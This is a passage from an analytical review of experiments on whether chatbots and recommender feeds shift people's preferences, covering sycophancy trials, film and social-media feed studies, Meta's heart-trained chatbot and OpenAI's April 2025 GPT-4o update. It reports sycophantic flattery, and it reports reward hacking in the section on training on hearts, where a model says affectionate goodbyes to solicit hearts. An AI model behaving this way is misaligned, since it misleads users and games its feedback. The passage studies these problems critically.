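Each $\Delta$ is a belief about how much better the human would be on a given quality. Each $b$ is how much that quality counts in people's choices, which is closer to a preference. A conversation could change the choice by changing either.

After talking to a chatbot, people rated AI 1.07 points higher for emotional support and 0.52 points higher for being non-judgemental. Those who had first wanted a human now found AI as supportive as those who had first wanted AI had expected. After talking to a person, participants rated human listeners 1.23 points higher for being non-judgemental, which may explain why so many in that group moved away from AI. Changes in belief of this size could account for the new choices even if people cared about support and judgement as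 much as before.

Calling these beliefs "corrected" is a slight overstatement. The human listeners were strangers earning $3.40, and they wrote about 15 words per message, compared with 57 for the chatbot. Participants who concluded that AI is a better listener than a stranger may have been right, but they had learned nothing about how it compares with a friend or what relying on it for a year would be like.

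Participants' experience also depended on whether they had wanted to talk to AI. Among people who had chosen AI, those who got it were 1.22 points more satisfied than those who got a human. Among people assigned to a chatbot, those who had wanted one rated the conversation better than those who hadn't, although a language model rated the chatbot's messages as equally empathetic in both groups. An existing preference for AI can apparently make a conversation with AI feel better, and so strengthen itself even when the chatbot behaves no differently.

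### A month of daily conversations

A choice made straight after a conversation may not last, so the researchers also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI. In it, 981 people used ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. On the first and last days, participants ticked whom they would want to talk to about personal issues. They could tick both AI and humans, and "human" no longer meant a stranger.

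| Topic of conversation | Chose AI, first and last day | Chose a human, first and last day |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

After adjusting for starting preferences for AI, the odds of choosing AI at the end were 3.03 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended group. The odds of choosing a human were 0.56 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. They were also lower in the open-ended group, but that difference could have been chance. Interest in AI therefore rose even among people who could talk about anything, although the paper's abstract reports that preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans only when conversations turned personal. The abstract's description does fit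 the shift away from humans. Some people in the open-ended group did discuss personal matters, and about 10% of that group's conversations were mainly emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group.

The trial had no group without a chatbot, but the non-personal group is a useful baseline. Its members also used ChatGPT every day and answered the same questions twice, and their answers hardly changed, so familiarity with ChatGPT doesn't explain the shift in the other groups.

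A bigger concern is that the groups differed from the start. The personal group began 11 points more interested in AI than the non-personal group, and if the groups were roughly equal in size, random assignment would rarely produce such a gap. Dropout may have caused it. The analysis kept only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly because the others had missed tasks or surveys. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to abandon a month of personal topics. Adjusting for people's first answers corrects part of this problem, but not any other differences between those who stayed in each group.

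Of the results, the 10-point fall in the share of the personal group choosing a human looks most like a change in preference. Merely discovering that ChatGPT listens well would give someone a reason to tick AI too, but not to stop ticking people. However, participants could have read the question as asking for everyone they would be happy to talk to, or only for their favourite. On the first reading, the fall means that some no longer wanted to take personal issues to people, while on the second, a higher opinion of AI could explain it by itself. The researchers didn't record whom participants actually turned to.

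In the researchers' analysis of the conversations, participants whose ChatGPT validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end, with nearly twice the odds for each standard deviation of extra validation. Expressions of affection were similarly linked to choosing AI. Validation and affection closely resemble the sycophancy and relationship-seeking that tuning on ratings increased in *PRISM-X*. But people who share more problems with a chatbot also get more validation from it, and how often participants shared problems predicted their choice almost as well as validation did. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary how much the chatbot validates people's feelings.

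### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, so that agreement might do harm.

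All three chatbots used GPT-4o. A written instruction made the sycophantic version affirm the user's views and reasoning. The model tended to agree even without this instruction, so the neutral version needed a second call to the model to remove validating language from its first draft.

Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They still preferred friends and family, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. This difference is 0.19 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider small. It appeared early and persisted through the three weeks.

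This result is weaker evidence of a changed preference than it first seems. The weekly question was about the participant's own chatbot, so the two groups were rating different products. People with identical tastes can give different answers if some of them have a chatbot they like more. The difference also appeared early, which fits this explanation because a gradual change in taste should have made it grow.

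The question about participants' social lives avoids this problem because it didn't concern the chatbot. People with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They didn't report spending less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot, while in the sycophantic group the difference was 0.13 points. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction.

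Participants in the sycophantic group felt about as well understood by other people as those in the neutral group did. This doesn't suggest that they had come to expect more understanding from their friends, which would be a change in what they want from friendship. The gap between how well they felt understood by people and by the chatbot was narrower mainly because the chatbot scored higher, which makes it less clear why their friends would have become less satisfying. Satisfaction was also an exploratory outcome, and the group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so there was no weekly baseline without AI.

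A shorter experiment by the same researchers suggests another explanation. After one conversation about a personal problem, 592 people imagined discussing it with someone they would normally confide in. Those who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand, and were more likely to feel they had talked about the problem enough. Someone who has just talked a problem through may not want to discuss it with friends that evening, even if she values their advice as much as before.

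In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the extra appeal of relationship-seeking chatbots shrank with time. Collecting ratings later might therefore reduce the reward for warmth but not for agreement. However, the two trials measured different things, and the chatbots used by Ibrahim and colleagues kept no memory of earlier conversations.

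### Willingness to apologise

An agreeable chatbot may also change what people do in a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

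In the live conversations, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change their own behaviour. The reductions were larger for the imagined disputes, at 28% and 21%. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 50% of those who had received sycophantic responses apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. The letters are closer to real behaviour than ratings, but this analysis was also exploratory.

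The Star's *Seeking a sounding board?* (2026) describes one of these conversations. A man had argued with his partner about whether he should have talked to his ex-girlfriend. At first he admitted he might be playing down his partner's feelings, but after a few messages he had decided she was in the wrong.

His opinion of who was at fault changed, but his preferences may not have. He may still have wanted to apologise whenever he behaved badly, but no longer believed he had done so in this case. The damage to the relationship could be the same even if his preferences did not change.

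The non-sycophantic chatbot in these experiments disapproved of what the user had done, so agreement may have lowered people's willingness to apologise, or criticism may have raised it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues did compare sycophantic and neutral chatbots, in a further 1,099-person study of conflicts. After one conversation, the sycophantic version hadn't made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blame isn't the same as willingness to apologise, so the findings don't directly conflict, but they suggest that a good part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the criticism.

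The evidence on whether a chatbot's agreement makes people think better of themselves is also mixed. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports experiments in which people discussed political issues such as gun control with a chatbot that validated or questioned their views, while a control group talked about cats and dogs. However, Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference between groups given sycophantic or neutral personal advice over three weeks in how favourably people compared themselves with the average person.

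### Which chatbot people return to

People tend to want to use an agreeable chatbot again. In the live conversations about real conflicts, participants who used the sycophantic version were about 13% more likely than the other group to say they would return to their chatbot for similar questions. They also trusted it more and rated its answers higher. But each participant used only one version, so they could compare it, at best, with a typical chatbot they had used before, and the other group's chatbot had just told its users they were wrong.

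Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 people who hadn't taken part in the three-week trial to have a short conversation with each of three unlabelled versions of the chatbot (sycophantic, neutral and challenging), then pick the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic version was picked by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging version were more likely to say that its advice was the most objective.

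An experiment by Hall and Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, suggests that people can learn less from a chatbot that agrees with them. According to Lee (2026), in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose AI that agrees"), 438 participants each discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and one was a popular model with its default behaviour. People who used the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who used the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth.

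The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. Lee reports that Hall and Hart lean towards the view that people's wish for validation has shaped AI more than AI has made people's thinking lazy. Their experiment fits that view but doesn't establish it, because it compared finished chatbots and didn't examine how the default one became agreeable. Lee gives the direction of these results but not their size, and notes that feeling one has learned something is different from making a better decision.

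All three experiments measured a preference that people may already have had. Training on ratings would reinforce itself only if spending time with an agreeable chatbot made people reward agreement more than they otherwise would. None of these trials tested that. Ibrahim and colleagues could have done so by offering the three unlabelled chatbots to people finishing their three-week trial. If those who had used the sycophantic version then picked it much more often than those who had used the neutral one, that would have shown that a few weeks of agreement strengthened their preference for it.

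### Paid volunteers and prompted chatbots

The longest of these trials lasted four weeks, with no follow-up afterwards. The results therefore don't show whether a preference would fade within days after someone stops using the chatbot or keep growing for years. Nearly all the outcomes are also self-reported, including the finding that people spent as much time with others as before.

People who join such trials may not be typical. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements* that these studies include only people willing to take part, and that participants who know researchers are recording their conversations may talk differently. Someone who finds a flattering chatbot irritating can normally stop using it, but participants in the three-week trial could earn a $10 bonus by finishing. The trial may therefore overstate the effect on people who would otherwise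 have stopped, and provide little evidence about people who choose to talk to a chatbot for hours a day.

The agreeable chatbots were fairly realistic, even though researchers made them agreeable with written instructions rather than by training them on ratings. Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic chatbot approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Across the 11 models they tested, AI approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. Hall and Hart's default chatbot was agreeable without any instructions. However, much of this evidence comes from GPT-4o and other older models, and newer ones may agree less.

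A written instruction also gives everyone in a group the same kind of chatbot. Training on each person's feedback would make the chatbot more agreeable with people who reward agreement than with people who don't. The average effects in these trials might therefore understate how such training would affect people who reward agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether some people were more susceptible and found no larger effects among those with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or greater trust in AI. But they checked a handful of traits chosen in advance, whereas the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained could use any cue that predicted a good rating.

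## Experiments on recommendations and social media feeds

Engineers have been personalizing recommenders for much longer than chatbots, so researchers have had more time to study the effects. Some experiments ran for months on services people already used, and researchers could often see what people watched or followed as well as what they said.

### Ratings that follow a prediction

One way to look for a change in taste is to show people a false prediction of how much they will like a film and see whether their own ratings move towards it. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) had people re-rate films. People mostly repeated their earlier ratings when they saw no prediction, but when they saw one, their ratings moved towards it, even if the researchers had altered it. People could also detect a system that manipulated its predictions, which may limit how far a company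 could push them.

In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues asked people to rate what they had just watched, so nobody had to remember an old film. These ratings also moved towards the altered predictions.

People's judgements tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A person's own recent ratings can have a similar effect. *Netflix Prize* (2009), a blog post about Netflix's public contest to improve its film predictions, gives the example of someone who watches three four-star films and then *Blade Runner*, which is a bit better, and gives it five stars. After a week of one-star films, the same person might give it four or even three. One contestant, Potter, found this pattern in Netflix's data and corrected for it to better estimate what people really liked.

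Anchoring by a prediction can be written as

$$r = q + a(p - q),$$

where $q$ is the rating a person would have given without help, $p$ is the prediction she sees and $a$ is the strength of the anchor. If she would have given a film 3.5 stars, sees a prediction of 4.5 and has an $a$ of 0.2, she gives it 3.7.

The extra 0.2 stars could have several explanations. A viewer may have liked the film no more than she otherwise would have, but been unsure whether to give it three and a half stars or four. She may barely remember the film and treat the prediction as a clue. Or the prediction may have made her like the film more, and only this would be a change in preference. Asking people straight after watching makes poor memory an unlikely explanation, but they could still be either using the scale differently or liking the film more. To distinguish these, a researcher could ask again a month later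 with no prediction on the screen, or let people choose between something similar and something different.

Anchoring can distort a recommender's data even if nobody's taste changes. In the example, the prediction was wrong by a full star, but the logged error is only 0.8, so the recommender looks more accurate than it is. If engineers train it on her rating of 3.7, it will keep overestimating how much she likes such films.

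### What a recommendation adds to a poster

A recommendation can lead someone to watch a film by reminding her that it exists, by telling her that she would probably like it, or by changing what she likes. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of the reminder and the information through a six-month experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them.

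For each of 1,006 users, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into groups of three with nearly equal predictions. In each group, they randomly picked one film that the site could recommend and ask about in surveys, one that it could only ask about in surveys, and one that it would neither recommend nor ask about.

The surveys showed users the posters of ten films. For each one they hadn't seen, users said what rating they expected to give it and how sure they were. After the survey, the site's home page showed eight recommended films with their predicted ratings.

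Among the films that the site had shown a user and the films matched to those films, users watched 1.2% of the control set, 1.4% of the survey-only set and 3.2% of the set that the site could recommend. Seeing a poster in a survey made little difference, while recommending a film more than doubled the chance that someone watched it. A looser measure, which counted any new rating as a viewing, gave 1.2%, 2.3% and 3.6%. That measure probably exaggerates the effect of the surveys, because they also prompted people to rate films they had seen long ago.

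Aridor and colleagues conclude that recommendations work mainly by giving people information. A June 2026 version of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), adds that this was particularly true for less experienced users. But a recommended film also appeared at the top of the home page, possibly on several visits, with a link to its details. Some of the extra viewing may have come from this prominence.

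The surveys test this more directly, and the changes they recorded were small. On average, a recommendation didn't make users surer about a film or bring their expected rating closer to the site's prediction. Among users who had been very unsure, expected ratings did move closer to the prediction, but by at most about a twentieth of a star. This may understate the effect, since anyone whom a recommendation persuaded to watch the film dropped out of the comparison. Recommendations also made people look for more information. Users opened the details page for 5.7% of recommended films, compared with 1.2% of similar films that appeared only in surveys.

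These users came to believe something different about a film, much like the listener who mistakenly believed that an album was live. Aridor and colleagues' model assumes that each user's enjoyment of each film is fixed and that she only has to discover it. Their experiment didn't test whether recommendations changed which kinds of film people enjoyed.

Discovery alone could still narrow what people watch. Users in the study were surer about films similar to ones they had already seen, and they were more likely to watch films they felt sure about. Someone who has seen *John Wick* may therefore pick *The Equalizer*, which MovieLens lists as one of the most similar films, over an unfamiliar drama that she would enjoy just as much. As she watches more action films, a recommender would probably infer that her taste for them is growing, even though she chose them only because she was surer what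 to expect.

### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

A short campaign can also change what a recommender shows people long afterwards. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week in spring 2022, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

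The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, against 2% of the second. During the campaign, the first group spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night and 2.18% more time overall. Their late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. Because it rarely showed them any, it never collected the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. In their explanation, the reminders supplied that evidence, and the recommender then showed these users more celebrity videos, though the users' tastes had not changed.

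Several results fit this explanation. The feed shifted towards categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in users' feeds before the campaign. The time users spent on live streams, which come from a separate part of the app, didn't change, so they probably hadn't become fonder of the app in general.

But the feed changed very little. Celebrity videos rose from 2.03% of recommendations to about 2.06%, and videos about games from 3.92% to about 4.07%. If the whole effect came from the users who saw a reminder because of the campaign, their late-night use must have nearly doubled. That is a large change to attribute to one clip of under 30 seconds and a slightly different feed.

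Users also became more likely to watch what they were shown in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better choices of video within each category. It could also mean that users had got into the habit of staying up and watching whatever came next. The researchers say they can't fully rule out that users had become more attached to the platform. They expected the largest changes in the feeds of users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The averages fit this prediction, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

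The study didn't measure users' tastes directly, so, as in the case of the music fan, it can't show whether the recommender found a taste or created one. Luo and colleagues favour the first explanation and describe the result as a better match between users and videos. But they base that judgement on engagement, and someone who keeps watching late into the night may wish she had taken the celebrity's advice.

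### What people engage with and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked people whether they wanted what a ranking algorithm picked for them. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

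Participants liked the algorithm's choices slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its choices of political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Those political tweets were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. When asked how each political tweet made them feel about their political opponents, participants reported feeling worse after the algorithm's choices, by 0.17 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

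So the algorithm served people's revealed preferences better than their stated ones, at least in politics. The accounts people followed can't explain the gap, because the comparison feed came from those same accounts. The gap also doesn't require any change in preferences. Someone can stop to read an infuriating tweet every day for years while consistently wishing she didn't see such tweets.

Ranking by stated preference also had drawbacks. The researchers built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person said they most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty collected. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. A larger pool might have produced a better feed, since polite tweets from opponents may have been rare among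 those twenty.

Milli and colleagues measured people's reactions to individual tweets seconds after they had read them. Someone who feels worse about her opponents after an angry tweet may have forgotten it a few hours later. To find out whether a feed has lasting effects, researchers have to assign people to different feeds and measure the effects later.

### Three months without the algorithm

For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to run an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. They recruited around 40,000 volunteers, according to the news report *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023). Some kept the usual algorithm, and others got a chronological feed, with the newest posts at the top.

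According to the news report, people with the chronological feed spent about half as much time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less abusive language and more posts from moderate friends. But their political attitudes didn't change significantly over the three-month study. The measures included disagreement on issues, political knowledge and affective polarisation, which is the tendency to dislike the other party's supporters and favour one's own.

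*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a companion experiment that changed one part of the feed instead of the whole ranking. During the same election, researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. The cut had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarisation, extremity of political views and belief in false claims.

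In experiments this large, an average effect of more than a few hundredths of a standard deviation would probably have shown up, so the results are good evidence that removing the algorithm or reducing like-minded content doesn't change the average user's politics within three months.

The results are weaker evidence about what the algorithm had done before. Facebook had been ranking posts for years when the experiment began, so any influence on participants' views could already have happened. In the earlier example, a recommender raised a user's taste from 0.6 to 0.86 in ten showings. Her taste rose only when she saw a video, so stopping the showings would have left it at 0.86. An experimenter who switched that recommender off and found no change might wrongly conclude that it had never had an effect.

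### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited 4,965 active American users, about a quarter of whom had been using the chronological feed. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some people therefore changed feeds, while the rest kept the one they already had.

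The table compares people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. The numbers are in standard deviations, and positive numbers on the political measures mean more conservative or more pro-Kremlin views.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
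| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Of the people who switched it on, 25.2% thought the Trump investigations were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept the chronological feed. Republicans and independents seemed to account for most of the change, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

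A shortage of participants doesn't explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect. About 3,760 people started on the algorithmic feed, three times as many as started on the chronological one. If the algorithm influenced people only while they used it, those who switched it off should have become less conservative by a similar amount, and that change would very probably have been detectable in a group that large.

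Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did. Of those who switched it on, 11.7% ended up following at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. As a result, posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of those who switched it on, so they would have kept seeing more of these posts even without the algorithm. People who switched the algorithm off mostly kept following the same accounts.

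This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from two different groups. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. People who had chosen a chronological feed may also react differently to an algorithm than people who had accepted the default. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for personality.

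Even if the explanation is right, the lasting change may be partly in the list of accounts a user follows and not in the user herself. Carroll and colleagues' model separates a user's situation from her state of mind, and this list belongs to her situation. Someone who follows an activist in July will still see that activist's posts in September, whether or not she has come to like them more. She may also have followed the activist because she had just learned that the account existed, just as a MovieLens user learned about a film. If clearing her list returned her views to where they started, the feed would have been maintaining the change. The change would be more clearly her own if her new views lasted or if she rebuilt the list from memory.

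### Why the results differ

The results of the experiments on Meta's platforms and on X are more consistent than their headlines make them seem. Both found that switching off an algorithm had no significant effect on political attitudes, and neither found an effect on affective polarisation. The main new result on X came from switching an algorithm on, which the Meta experiment didn't test.

The length of the experiments can't explain the difference, since the Meta study lasted longer. The platform might explain it. Gauthier and colleagues point out that X is unusually political and that its algorithm favoured conservative content, so an algorithm that promoted both sides equally might have moved people in both directions and left the average unchanged. The questions may also matter, because opinions about a current investigation or a foreign leader are probably easier to change in seven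 weeks than a long-held party allegiance.

A feed designed to affect hostility between parties, or affective polarisation, can change even that. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers did so by using a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility up or down in X's feed. That intervention targeted one kind of post, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for instance, the chronological feed contained less abuse but more content from untrustworthy sources.

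Studies of YouTube have mostly looked for filter bubbles, in which personalised recommendations show people only what they already agree with. According to Gauthier and colleagues, these studies have found little evidence of them. Milli and colleagues say people often reach extreme YouTube channels through their own subscriptions or links on other sites, which suggests they were already looking for such content. But a subscription can also result from an earlier recommendation, just as X's algorithm partly influenced which accounts people followed. Counting every subscription as the user's free choice would therefore understate the algorithm's influence.

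### Feeds compared with personalisation

All the trials that replaced an algorithmic feed with a chronological one compared whole ranking systems, so they did not isolate the effect of personalisation. A chronological feed is also personal, because the user chose the accounts in it, and the algorithmic feed differed from it in many ways unrelated to fitting posts to the individual. On X, posts the algorithm picked averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 for posts in the chronological feed, so people who switched the algorithm on saw more posts that were popular in general.

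Some of the algorithm's choices seem to have matched users' politics poorly. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts Democrats saw in the algorithmic feed, compared with 5.4% in the chronological one. Matching posts to their existing politics should have lowered that share. The rightward shift on X may therefore have come more from what the algorithm promoted to everyone than from personalisation. To isolate the effect of personalisation, a platform would have to keep the same ranking system for everyone and vary how much of each user's own history it could use.

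Political attitudes are also only one kind of preference, and perhaps one that is unusually hard to change. People discuss them with friends, hear about them on television and may see them as part of who they are. Fewer such influences reinforce a taste for a type of video or a style of joke, so results about political attitudes may not apply to those tastes.

X's algorithm changed the mix of news and entertainment far more than it changed the political balance. News organisations supplied 11.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 26.7% in the chronological one. Entertainment accounts supplied 51.6%, compared with 42.4%. The researchers didn't ask whether people came to want less news, but switching the algorithm on had no detectable effect on how many news or entertainment accounts people followed. This is weak evidence that seven weeks of the algorithmic feed didn't change people's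 taste for news, since many people may keep following news accounts after losing interest in them.

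## Records from deployed chatbots

None of the randomised trials trained a chatbot on its own users' reactions. Companies do this, and a few have published some of the results. Their records cover far more people than any trial, but the companies collected them mainly to improve a product, not to find out whether users' preferences had changed.

### Training on hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to get more hearts. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, so the researchers built a dataset of a million examples in which a tenth of the replies had a heart. They trained a reward model on this dataset to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. The reward model predicted very accurately how many hearts ten earlier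 versions of the chatbot had received in live tests, but it was poor at telling true replies from false ones.

Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with this reward model and two others, for helpfulness and safety. They made three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, and randomly assigned each user to one. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

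| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

A million prompts at the baseline rate receive about 1,000 hearts, so the other two versions received roughly 100 and 280 more. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. Even that interval assumes every prompt is independent, although one enthusiastic user may send dozens.

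Replies became more cheerful but hardly changed in length. Affectionate goodbyes, such as "bye, sending love!", also became more common. Users often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, even to a user typing gibberish. Han and colleagues treat this as reward hacking.

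They describe the fall in helpfulness as 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one, but these percentages mean little because the score comes from a Bradley–Terry reward model, in which only differences matter. The larger fall, of 0.25 points, suggests that a rater would prefer the baseline version's typical answer about 56% of the time. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, even justified ones, so the heart reward model sometimes marked good refusals down, which probably explains the rise in safety violations.

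### What an extra heart could mean

Because Meta assigned users at random, the extra hearts very probably came from the training. They may reflect better service, since the largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warmer reply may be what the user wanted.

The chatbot may instead have become better at soliciting hearts. More frequent goodbyes can't account for much of the 28% increase. If a reply with "bye" gets twice as many hearts as an average one, raising the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase total hearts by only about 2%. But both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, so they were also steering conversations towards an end in other ways, and users tend to give hearts at the end.

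A third possibility is that the users changed. Someone who spends weeks with an affectionate chatbot might come to want affection from it, or get into the habit of pressing the heart. Hearts, like clicks, depend on both the output and the user, so a rise in the average doesn't show which changed.

To test whether the affectionate version had changed its users, Meta could have switched everyone back to the baseline version and checked whether those users still gave more hearts. To tell whether the affectionate version served people better or only solicited more hearts, Meta would have needed another measure, such as asking people the next day whether the conversation had helped. Han and colleagues report neither check, and they don't state how long the test ran or whether the difference in hearts grew.

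They chose hearts partly because hearts correlate with retention. When the share of a new user's first-day replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that she was still active in her second week were 8% higher. Hearts may not cause users to return, though, since someone who likes the chatbot on her first day is likely both to give hearts and to come back. Even if hearts do cause users to return, the 28% increase amounts to only 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%.

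Meta fitted one chatbot model to the people who give hearts and then gave it to everyone, including people who don't, so this was not personalisation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In response, the company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

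OpenAI published two accounts of the sycophantic GPT‑4o update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more specific. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

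A made-up example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 2 points above. Training on the primary reward alone favours the frank answer, but if the primary reward has a weight of 0.6 and the thumbs signal 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points higher. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. It also hasn't published a separate test of each change, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal. The first account mentions thumbs ratings as an established part of training, which suggests that OpenAI changed how it used them in April.

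OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. None of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and the results of its other automated tests looked good. In a live trial, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it.

That live trial was a weak check because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. If training on thumbs ratings makes a model more flattering, that model will tend to do well in a trial scored partly on those ratings. People may also enjoy each flattering reply but object to the pattern once they notice it, which ratings of single replies can't capture.

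Afterwards OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each launch, treat personality and reliability problems as reasons to block a launch, and give more weight to testers' impressions even when the numbers look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases. Its first account had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose among personalities and adjust the chatbot as they talk. A choice of personalities lets users ask for more flattery as well as avoid it.

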